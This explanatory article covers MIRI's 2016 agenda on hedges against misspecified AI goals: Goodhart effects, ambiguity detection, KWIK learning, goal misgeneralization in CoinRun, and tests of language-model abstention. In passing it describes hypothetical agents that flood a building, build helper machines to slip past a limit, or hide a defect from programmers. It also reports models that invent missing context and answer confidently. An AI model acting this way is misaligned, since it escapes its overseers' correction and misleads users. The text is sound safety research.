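# Conservative concepts, mild optimization and ambiguity detection as hedges against misspecified AI goals

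## MIRI's 2016 agenda and the problem of misspecified goals

A misspecified goal is an objective that differs from what an AI system's designers wanted. Designers nearly always use a *proxy*, a measurable objective that stands in for the one they care about, such as a game's score in place of playing well. In July 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the long-term risks of AI, published a research agenda of eight open problems. Several of them concern how to limit the damage from a proxy that is expected to be wrong somewhere. Four of these involve hedges, which are design features that limit the harm from a misspecified goal: detecting ambiguity in the training data, learning conservative concepts, optimizing mildly, and removing a system's incentives to gather resources or resist correction.

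### Why a small error grows

IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code. Line count is a passable measure of the work that went into a program until pay depends on it. Programmers then have a reason to write longer programs than the job needs, and line count becomes a worse guide to productivity. The example comes from *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on what Goodhart's law means for AI. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his 1975 wording, in which an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

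Random noise is enough to produce a weak form of the effect. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error. Picking the option with the highest M selects partly for a high G and partly for a large positive error, so the option's true value is predictably lower than its score. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances s² and e², an option that scores m has an expected true value of m·s²/(s² + e²). The expected shortfall is proportional to m, so it grows as harder selection raises m.

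Noise does more harm when it is uneven across options. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are truly worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are truly worth minus $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate among them usually exceeds every estimate for the good five. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the maximum creates a bias that grows as more options are added.

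The variant that matters most for advanced AI is the one Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal: selection pushes the world into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model too simple for the facts, which fits well only over the range where somebody collected data. Suppose the true value of doing an amount x of something is x − x²/100, and the designers, who have only seen x between 0 and 5, adopt plain x as their proxy. Within that range the proxy is off by 5 percent at most. A system that can push x to 50 reaches the best outcome available. At 100 all the value has gone, and at 200 the outcome is worth minus 200 while the proxy reads plus 200. The error in the formula was the same throughout, and only the reach of the optimizer changed. (Their two remaining variants involve interventions that break the causal link between measure and goal,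 and other agents who exploit the measure.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, uses the term "edge instantiation" for the tendency of the best-scoring solution to lie at an extreme of the solution space that the designer never considered. In the IBM case, that solution would be an endless file of code that does nothing. The usual explanation, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that an optimizer whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something people care about. *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to train an AI to make humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that the way to get the most smiles is to make each one as small as possible, which would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces.

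Patching a flawed objective tends to replace one problem with another. In thought experiments about very capable agents, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the building because more water scores higher. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines to carry the water. If the score is capped so that a full cauldron earns 1 and nothing earns more, the agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by repeatedly refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. A weak agent given the same flawed objective might well just carry four buckets. Tests on weak systems would then look fine, which is part of the worry.

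The argument is less general than it can sound. When goal and proxy follow a joint normal distribution and correlate positively, picking the highest proxy value is still the best available strategy, and *Goodhart's Curse* concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the stronger effect applies. *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often confuse. It is trivially true that maximizing a proxy serves the true goal less well than maximizing the goal directly, but the substantive claim that hard maximization of the proxy eventually makes things *worse* fails for some pairs of proxy and goal. The case for hedging therefore rests on a judgement that human goals have many dimensions, that any practical proxy will omit some of them, and that a capable system will be able to bring about outcomes where the omission matters.

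### The agenda and its eight problems

MIRI (2016) announced the project in May of that year. Half its team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. The agenda followed in July, with Yudkowsky as a fourth author. Until then MIRI had mostly worked on the mathematics of idealized reasoning, in a programme called agent foundations that made no assumption about when or how advanced AI would arrive. The new work had two premises, listed in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the slides for a talk that August: future AI might be substantially similar to present-day machine learning, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, might come soon. The stated goal was to know how to train smarter-than-human systems to perform large, useful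 tasks.

The authors' opening example is a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies. They would be unhappy with a plan to cover the land in robotic laboratories that run fast experiments and wreck the biosphere. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask how to get the former kind of plan reliably, and they break the question into eight problems:

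1. *Inductive ambiguity identification*: detecting cases that the training data leave open, and reporting them.
2. *Robust human imitation*: copying what a person would do on hard tasks.
3. *Informed oversight*: training a system to act in ways that its overseer can assess accurately.
4. *Generalizable environmental goals*: pursuing goals about the world, as opposed to goals about sensor readings.
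5. *Conservative concepts*: learning categories that leave out atypical and borderline examples.
6. *Impact measures*: penalizing unnecessary side effects.
7. *Mild optimization*: achieving a goal well enough, then stopping.
8. *Averting instrumental incentives*: removing the default reasons to deceive operators or compete for resources.

MIRI's researchers wanted a solution that did not depend on the system being ignorant of some discoverable fact or failing to think of a particular strategy, because more capable systems will lose those limitations. They had in mind guarantees of the kind "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", which is far stricter than the usual standard in machine learning. Some later methods work well on average but would still have failed this test.

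Taylor and colleagues divide the research by two aims, borrowing the names from MIRI's earlier agenda. *Value specification* means making it easier to write the intended goal as an objective. *Error tolerance* means designing systems that avoid large side effects and harmful incentives even when the objective is imperfect. They do not sort all eight problems under these headings. They write that some problems serve only one aim while others serve both, and that the line between the aims is blurry because people also value protection against fallible programmers. Their conclusion groups the problems by what a solution would achieve, and treats averting instrumental incentives separately. Problems 1 to 3 would help humans oversee a system. Problem 4, on environmental goals, would help specify what the operators care about, and is the clearest case of value specification. Conservative concepts,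 impact measures and mild optimization would let a system fail gracefully and allow its operators to test and modify it while it runs.

MIRI's 2016 agenda gives ambiguity detection as an example of value specification when it describes the earlier agenda, but the chart in *New paper* (2016), the institute's announcement, lists it under error tolerance with six of the other seven problems. Both placements are defensible, because the operator's answer to a query improves the specification and the pause before the answer limits the harm.

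Ambiguity detection was meant to keep a system from silently settling on one reading of its training data when the data fit several. Conservative concepts were meant to rule out odd specimens that technically meet a definition, like an extremely tiny screwdriver that happens to be cheap to make. Mild optimization was meant to avoid the search for the last fraction of a score, where the flaws of an objective are most likely to surface. Averting instrumental incentives was meant to prevent behavior that helps with almost any goal, including a wrong one. For example, a system might conceal a defect from programmers who would otherwise repair it.

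MIRI explained the difference between ambiguity detection and conservative concepts with a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and notices the cat. A robot that detects ambiguity recognizes that its training has not settled whether cats are food, so it asks. A robot with a conservative concept of food assumes that the cat is excluded and continues without asking. The first robot needs a human available to answer, and the second will sometimes refuse good ingredients.

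None of these was meant to be sufficient alone. MIRI hoped that a system with all the features would justify much more confidence than a system with any single one, and wanted alternatives in case some of the problems proved unsolvable. However, *Goodhart's Curse* explains that a hedge is also a formal definition that somebody has to write, so a strong optimizer may find the gap in the definition of "mild" or "conservative" just as it would find the gap in the original goal. A hedge helps to the extent that it reduces the total search for gaps. If it only adds another constraint to search around, it may help very little.

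### Origins in task-directed AI

Most of the hedges had appeared a few months earlier on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment. There they applied to *task-directed AGI*, a system that carries out a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can consult its user before and during a task, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Adequately describing "cure cancer" without killing the patients is hard, but may be simpler than adequately describing everything people value. The article claims only a modest gain, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

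Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page begun in March and last updated in April, used the example of ordering a system to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The difficulty is that the order means "just paint the cars pink", but the "just" is unstated. The system should not paint everything else pink to be sure of catching every car, fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or use poisonous paint because it costs less. Of the five subproblems he listed, conservatism, a safe impact measure, ambiguous inductions and mild optimization went into the agenda under nearly the same names. The fifth, "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", concerns a system that learns to get a button pressed when its users meant it to fetch strawberries, and is closely related to the agenda's problem of environmental goals. Averting instrumental incentives had no heading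 of its own, but its content appears in the requirements that the car painter have a working abort button and no drive to self-improve or to control more resources than the paint job needs.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains how the proposals were meant to work together. An agent that keeps its impact low may still try so hard to reduce that impact to exactly zero that it breaks a slightly flawed measure of impact. An agent that optimizes only mildly is less likely to break the measure. This approach comes from computer security, where designers make each part safe on its own, then design the rest of the system as if that part had a flaw.

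The other main source of the agenda was Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a more empirical agenda that researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere had published that June. Taylor and colleagues credit him with many of the initial ideas in MIRI's agenda, especially human imitation and informed oversight. Christiano was also the sharpest critic of the Arbital approach. In comments on Yudkowsky's page, he argued that nearly all of the subproblems should become ordinary learning problems. If humans reject plans with huge side effects, an agent can learn from the rejections that such effects are bad, and nobody has to define impact by hand. He accepted that designers might later need to pay special attention to the parts that proved hard to learn, but starting there seemed odd to him.

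In their exchange on Arbital, Christiano proposed taking any genie that is safe because it consults a human and replacing most of the consultations with predictions of the human's answers. The modified system should fail catastrophically only if a prediction is wrong or the original genie was unsafe. He thought wrong predictions about people would mostly produce ordinary mistakes, since even a crude model of a person would predict that the person does not want to die. Yudkowsky answered that a system searching for plans its user would approve may find one the user would approve by mistake, and that plan can be lethal even though the prediction was correct. He also expected "avoid unnecessary effects, and check the large ones with me" to be much easier to teach than the whole of human value, but Christiano doubted that it was any easier. Hand-designed hedges are mostly unnecessary if Christiano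 was right, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies that learning from approval needs some other safeguard against plans approved by mistake.

### What became of the agenda at MIRI

MIRI's commitment to the agenda was real but short. In July 2016 the institute planned to spend about half of its research time on it, and an August strategy post (MIRI, 2016) confirmed the split and named Taylor as the lead. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* scores progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and classes most work on the agenda as either error tolerance or value specification. The institute had predicted a 3 in both categories for 2016, but it gave itself a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification, and forecast a 1 in each for 2017. These scores are only a rough measure of progress on the new agenda, because both categories also included work from the older one. Logical uncertainty, a core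 topic of the older agenda, got a 5 for 2016.

According to the same update, MIRI's senior staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner than they had believed, and that if it did, it was more likely to resemble existing machine learning. Taylor and her co-authors had written the agenda for that scenario. MIRI nevertheless put its new effort into exploratory research directions, which it kept private at least through late 2017, partly for fear of speeding up AI development. By then Taylor was working with colleagues on a different question, whether idealized prediction methods could give rise to misaligned agents inside themselves.

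She later published a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS abbreviates the agenda's title), which traces her interest in machine learning systems to about March 2016. MIRI staff afterwards cited it when explaining why the problems did not seem tractable enough for a heavy focus. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI likewise wrote that it still considered the problems highly important and returned to them regularly, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers who had worked on the agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms. Their departure was the main reason MIRI spent a little under $2.1 million in 2017, compared with a central estimate of $2.25 million.

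Some work on the subject continued under other headings. MIRI counted Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects, which he and Manheim expanded into their 2018 paper, as progress on "robust delegation", a branch of agent foundations. That paper does not cite the 2016 agenda, although Garrabrant worked at MIRI. MIRI concentrated on its new, engineering-heavy research until 2020, and later made policy and communications its top priority.

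Researchers outside MIRI read the agenda early on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites it among the taxonomies of safety problems it builds on. The paper proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training an agent to pursue it, which is much closer to Christiano's side of the argument than to Yudkowsky's.

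## Detecting when the training data do not settle the answer

Ambiguity detection, the first problem on MIRI's list, requires a system to notice the cases its training data leave open and to report them. Later evidence on language models suggests that a system can have some ability to notice such cases without the ability to report them. The problem's full name, inductive ambiguity identification, comes from MIRI's 2014 agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses nearly the same problem under the heading of robustness to distributional change, and Taylor and colleagues considered the underlying technical challenge the same.

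### Why a confidence score is not enough

The agenda introduces the problem with an old parable. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They discover that the Soviet tanks were all photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network has learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told MIRI's researchers about a similar case in his own laboratory. His colleagues had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, the size of the bubbles in the slides varied with the day, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the bubbles.

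The concepts "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" both fit the army's photographs perfectly. They would also fit any more photographs from the same two days, so collecting those would not help tell the concepts apart. They differ only on an American tank in sunshine or a Soviet tank under cloud, and the training set contains neither.

The probability that most classifiers attach to each answer does not measure whether the training data settle that answer. It comes from one fitted rule and mostly reflects how far the picture lies from that rule's boundary. If the rule is that bright pictures show Soviet tanks, the network would label a very bright photograph of an American tank "Soviet" with near certainty. The operators need to know whether another rule with equal support gives a different answer, and they cannot learn that from a single rule.

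Taylor and colleagues go through several existing methods that do better. A Bayesian classifier keeps a probability distribution over many possible settings of its parameters. If one of its variables tracks whether light levels matter, it will become uncertain about the American tank in sunshine, but somebody has to make sure that it has that variable. Conformal prediction outputs a set of plausible labels that contains the right one about 95 percent of the time, provided new cases resemble old ones. For a system where one error could be a disaster, being wrong one time in twenty is not good enough. (Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, addresses a different question, since every plausible rule may agree about a very strange picture.)

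The closest approach is active learning, in which a learner keeps several hypotheses and asks a human to label the examples that would separate them, such as an American tank in sunshine. Its usual guarantees assume that later cases come from a distribution the learner could already sample during training. Deploying the system can itself break that assumption, for example if the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks. *Reliable prediction* also points out that a learner free to choose its own questions may choose weird ones that teach it little. The Arbital page *inductive ambiguity* questions whether minimizing the number of labels is the right problem. A person with the tank photographs might instead describe the candidate categories in words and ask which one the army meant.

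### "Knows what it knows"

A framework from 2008 offered the kind of guarantee MIRI wanted. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, were working on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and its own actions determine which examples it sees. They needed a learner that would stay accurate however its inputs arose. Their framework, KWIK for short, is a game between a learner and an adversarial environment. Both know a set H of hypotheses, each of which maps inputs to outputs, an accuracy ε and a permitted failure probability δ. The environment secretly picks the true rule from H, and then each round goes as follows:

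1. The environment presents any input it likes, whether or not it resembles earlier ones.
2. The learner outputs either an estimate or "I don't know".
3. If the estimate is more than ε away from the true value, the learner has failed the entire run.
4. If the learner outputs "I don't know", it observes the outcome for that input, possibly with noise.

A KWIK algorithm must keep the probability of a failed run below δ and the total number of "I don't know" outputs below a fixed bound. Without the bound, a learner could succeed by never answering.

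When H is finite and observations are noise-free, the learner works by elimination, keeping every hypothesis that fits all observations so far. If the remaining hypotheses agree about a new input, it outputs their shared answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", observes the outcome, and deletes the hypotheses that predicted it incorrectly. Each "I don't know" leads to at least one deletion, and the true hypothesis is never deleted, so the learner outputs "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

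Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he or she is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner sees who has come in and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. With four patrons (Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee), any of the four could be the instigator and any of the other three the peacemaker, so there are 12 hypotheses and at most 11 admissions of ignorance. Suppose that Ann is the instigator and Bob the peacemaker.

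| Patrons present | Hypotheses predicting a fight | Hypotheses predicting none | Learner's output | What happens | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 12 | No fight | No fight | 12 |
| Ann, Cal | 4 | 8 | I don't know | Fight | 4 |
| Bob, Dee | 0 | 4 | No fight | No fight | 4 |
| Ann, Dee | 1 | 3 | I don't know | Fight | 1 |

Two admissions are enough here. The first admission in this problem always deletes at least three hypotheses, so the learner never needs all 11. On the third evening the learner still cannot tell whether the instigator is Ann or Cal, but it can answer because neither of them is in the bar. It outputs "I don't know" only when its remaining uncertainty affects the case at hand. Elimination also scales much better than memorizing what each crowd does. For 20 patrons, elimination needs at most 379 admissions, while memorizing could need one for each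 of more than a million possible crowds.

Another of the paper's examples shows the difference between fitting the data and knowing what they determine. An agent travels through a network of roads, where the cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features and the weights are unknown. After one trip along the middle route, it has seen that a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and a road with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression might produce weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit perfectly. These weights make the middle route look cheapest at 13, so the agent would take it forever, although the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the data determine. A road with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the data. The data do not determine the cost of a road with features [0, 0, 1], so the agent has a reason to try it.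 With d features and no noise, the learner needs to answer "I don't know" at most d times.

A learner has to admit ignorance more often when the data are noisy. It can learn the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, after at most (1/2ε²)·ln(2/δ) admissions, one per toss. Being within 5 percentage points with 99 percent confidence takes about 1,060 tosses.

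### When the true rule is not among the hypotheses

All of this assumes that the true rule is in H. Suppose that the bar has no instigator or peacemaker. Ann and Cal dislike each other, and a fight breaks out exactly when both are present. The learner starts with the same 12 hypotheses.

When Ann and Cal come in together there is a fight, which leaves four hypotheses. Ann then comes with Dee, Cal with Dee, and Ann with Bob. Each time, the remaining hypotheses disagree, so the learner says "I don't know". No fight follows, which rules out one more hypothesis. After the learner has said "I don't know" four times in all, the only hypothesis left is that Cal is the instigator and Dee the peacemaker. The learner then predicts a fight when Cal comes in with Bob, but there is none. It predicts a quiet evening when Ann, Cal and Dee come in together, but there is a fight. It gives no warning that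 either prediction might be wrong, and because it observes outcomes only after saying "I don't know", it never receives the evidence that would correct it.

The elimination algorithm can detect this situation if no hypothesis survives, because the true rule must then lie outside H. In a yes-or-no problem, however, at least one hypothesis always survives. The learner asks only when some of the remaining hypotheses predict yes and others predict no, so either answer will match at least one of them. A learner that starts with 12 hypotheses, all of them wrong, will therefore always end up with at least one of them.

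Li and colleagues list the case where the true hypothesis is missing from the learner's set as an open problem for KWIK learning. Taylor and colleagues regard it as one of the framework's main weaknesses, because no system small enough to build will have the real world among its hypotheses. They point to an "agnostic" version of KWIK by Szita and Szepesvári that handles some of these cases, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when every hypothesis is linear. Efficient KWIK algorithms also exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear functions, and not for modern neural networks.

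In the 2016 talk, Taylor and colleagues describe MIRI's attempt to weaken the assumption. The system has a prior Q over possible rules, and there is an unknown better prior P. Instead of requiring Q to be right, they require it to contain a grain of truth: for some number k, every rule f satisfies Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k. It follows that no event can be more than k times as likely under P as under Q. If k is 1,000 and a system keeps the probability of a catastrophe below one in a million by its own reckoning, the probability under P is below one in a thousand. Early results suggested that a learner could do fairly well on this assumption and avoid catastrophes in at least some settings, but the work was unfinished when the researchers moved on. (Later theorists let an agent hand control to a mentor when its hypotheses diverge.)

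### The coin at the end of the level

Trained networks are a harder case than the bar because nobody writes out the hypotheses. Training settles on one rule, and the designers find out which one when the conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward.

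When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally went straight past it to the end of the level. They still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from a misspecified reward, since the reward in CoinRun was correct. A system can thus learn the wrong goal from the right objective if the training data also fit another goal. Langosco and colleagues cite Yudkowsky, Taylor and other MIRI researchers, but not the 2016 agenda.

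Their follow-up tests suggest that the ambiguity goes beyond two readings. The agents had two trained parts, an "actor" that picks moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were high near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them, which suggests a third reading, "reach the wall". When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The same reward had produced different proxies in two parts of one agent, so anyone who used the critic to predict the agent's behavior would have been misled.

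In a maze experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. This is a mistake if the designers cared about shape, but not if they cared about color. The training data don't settle which they meant, so an ambiguity detector should stop the agent here and refer the choice to the designers.

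A little more variety in training fixes the coin problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. In KWIK terms, each displaced coin is an observation that rules out the hypothesis "go right". But this fix depends on the designers already knowing which two things to separate, and ambiguity detection is meant for cases where they do not.

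### Training a network to hold several readings

One approach is to make a network learn several rules at once, then check where the rules disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed such a method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their running example is a classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. DivDis needs the labeled training pictures plus a batch of unlabeled pictures from the new setting, some of which might show cows in a desert.

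The network has one shared body and several "heads", each of which outputs its own answer. Training minimizes the sum of three terms. The first is each head's error on the labeled pictures, so every head must fit the training data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the *unlabeled* pictures, which is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. It equals the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the joint distribution of the two heads' answers to the distribution they would have if they were independent. The third term stops a head from giving nearly every unlabeled picture the same label.

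Making the heads' answers independent pushes one head toward the animal and another toward the background. Rewarding opposite answers instead could produce a head that always reverses another's output on the new pictures. That head would be using the same feature, so it would have learned nothing new.

In the second stage, the program ranks the unlabeled pictures by how much the heads disagree, a human labels the top few, and the program keeps the head with the most correct answers. This eliminates hypotheses as KWIK does, except that the network has to build them first.

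Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, a set of bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training data appears over water and every landbird over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. DivDis reached 82.4 percent, while an ordinary ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8 percent. Letting a human choose between those two networks raised the score only to 36.0 percent, because both had learned the background, which is the easier feature. This is a serious problem for the common practice of measuring uncertainty by whether separately trained networks agree. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. It did less well on CelebA, a standard set of celebrity faces, where its worst-group accuracy was only 55 percent. Lee and colleagues do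 not discuss MIRI's work and reached a similar idea from the machine learning literature on underspecified data.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, examined how much this success depends on favorable conditions. DivDis works best when the two features are uncorrelated in the unlabeled pictures, agreeing on half of them. A rival method, D-BAT, pushes for complete disagreement and works best when the features always conflict. Away from these conditions accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining lowered it by up to 20. Using more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement, although covering many readings was supposed to be the method's advantage. Benoit and colleagues also note that the second stage cannot recover the right hypothesis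 if the network has not already found it.

Researchers at Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, took a similar approach to goals. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines *concept extrapolation* as safely extending a concept or goal from the narrow training context where it was defined to a more general one. The method is meant to solve "model splintering", in which concepts shift as the world changes. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to the coin problem. The agent trained on the usual levels and then explored 50 levels with displaced coins and no reward information. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

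The researchers then tested two agents on 50,000 levels each. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two candidates without asking anyone. The other showed a human two images, one scored highly by each candidate, and the human picked the right one, providing a single bit of information.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy of moving and jumping right | 55.50% |
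| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent, no human answer | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human answer | 71.70% |

The fixed policy scores high because the character often bumps into the coin by accident. The standard agent scored 3.6 percentage points higher than the fixed policy, the prudent agent 9.9 and the agent with one human answer 16.2, which is a large gain from one question. The paper's full title calls this "solving" goal misgeneralization, which is too strong because the best agent still misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels, although some of those misses may come from poor play. The paper cites MIRI's 2014 agenda as a general reference on alignment, but not the 2016 agenda.

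ACE was proprietary at the time, but Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later described a version for image and text classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. This version trains the heads to disagree confidently on the few examples where they already disagree most, rather than to disagree everywhere or to be independent. The user supplies a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the fraction of new cases where the concepts give different answers. With 1,000 unlabeled pictures, two heads and a bound of 0.1, the program picks the 50 pictures most likely to be "no" for the first head and "yes" for the second, and another 50 for the reverse. It trains the heads toward those answers and applies no such training to the other 900 pictures.

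This removes some of the fragility that Benoit and colleagues found. Averaged over six datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat the other methods when the concepts disagreed on a tenth of cases, and ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat them when the concepts disagreed on half or more. ACE did poorly when the true rate of disagreement fell below the bound, so the user still has to know something about that rate or infer it from how well the heads fit held-out data. The researchers used the true test labels to match each head to a concept, so the scores measure whether any head learned the right reading, and a user would still have to work out which one did.

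### Unanswerable questions and language models

The agenda was concerned with training data that do not settle what the operators want, whereas most tests of ambiguity detection in language models use questions that leave out information needed to answer them. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, the right reply depends on the dog's weight, which training cannot supply. The two issues overlap when a user's intention is unclear, and in both the system should notice what is missing and say so.

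The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, be out of date, depend on personal opinion, lack necessary context or leave the user's intention unclear. For mathematics and science, the researchers took standard problems and deleted everything before the final question. They counted a response as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing. A small language model scored the responses and was right on 88 percent of a hand-checked sample, so small differences between models mean little. The paper is about whether users can rely on such systems, and it does not build on MIRI's agenda.

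In tests of 20 models, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained ranged from nearly all on one set of unknown facts to nearly none on a set of medical cases with missing details. Meta's Llama abstained about as often with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, which isolates the effect of the extra training. Abstention fell by 24 percent on average, including in mathematics and science, the subjects the extra training had targeted. The models often invented the missing context and then solved the resulting problem. Increasing one model's reasoning allowance from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of unanswerable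 problems and declined on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results on this point.

In Tülu 3, a family of models with openly published training stages, abstention mostly improved when developers fine-tuned the models on example answers and human preferences, except on questions with missing context. It then dropped when they trained the models by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward in this stage favors definite, confident replies. As in CoinRun, two different goals can also earn the same reward. If every training problem has an answer, "always produce an answer" scores as well as "produce an answer when the question determines one", and nothing in the data favors the second. Including some unanswerable problems would be like moving the coin in 2 percent of levels.

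The models' written reasoning often expressed uncertainty about these questions, but they gave definite answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. This failure to report what they detect would also explain why a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models in the AbstentionBench tests, with little increase in needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues think such a prompt is useful but unlikely to fix the underlying weakness. All the models they tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores describe that generation. The explanation in terms of rewards applies to any later model whose training rewards only definite answers.

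### The cost of asking

One objection to ambiguity detection is that every real task leaves something open, so the system could ask too many questions. A system told to paint cars pink could ask about the shade, the order, the hubcaps and what counts as a car, and its owners would soon switch it off. KWIK theory makes the objection precise. Suppose the true rule is that some subset of n yes-or-no conditions must all hold. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner must avoid mistakes entirely, and can need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 conditions, it could ask roughly a million questions to avoid at most 41 mistakes.

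A system need not resolve an ambiguity until something depends on it. The learner in the bar answered correctly about Bob and Dee without knowing who the instigator was. Asking about the distinction instead of the individual case also helps. In CoinRun, one human answer settled which of two goals to pursue in 50,000 levels, whereas a system that asked about each level separately would have been useless.

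Designers can also let the learner make a limited number of mistakes, so that it can ask fewer questions. This is sensible for sorting email but not for anything irreversible. MIRI's standard was zero *significant* mistakes, which allows minor ones, but somebody then has to specify which mistakes are significant, and that specification can also be wrong.

A third option is to act on a compromise between the readings, as the prudent agent did. That agent achieved more than half of the improvement that came from the human answer. CoinRun suits this approach because a character can pick up the coin and then keep moving right. When two readings conflict directly, as with whether the cat counts as food, there may be no useful compromise.

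The models' main failure in the AbstentionBench tests was that they abstained too rarely. When they did abstain, they were usually right to. They could have asked many more questions before the burden of asking became the limiting factor.

A harder problem is that a human may not understand the question. In the successful experiments, anyone could tell the two readings apart from a picture: coin or wall, bird or background. A more capable system may have readings that differ in ways no picture would show clearly. *Reliable prediction* mentions avoiding weird questions by asking only questions drawn from a realistic model of what people ask. That would keep the questions intelligible but limit them to ordinary situations, and MIRI's researchers were worried about extraordinary plans.

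## Learning concepts that exclude borderline cases

A system with conservative concepts depends less on human answers because it stays within a narrow version of each category. Its designers accept that it will reject some good options.

### The burrito problem

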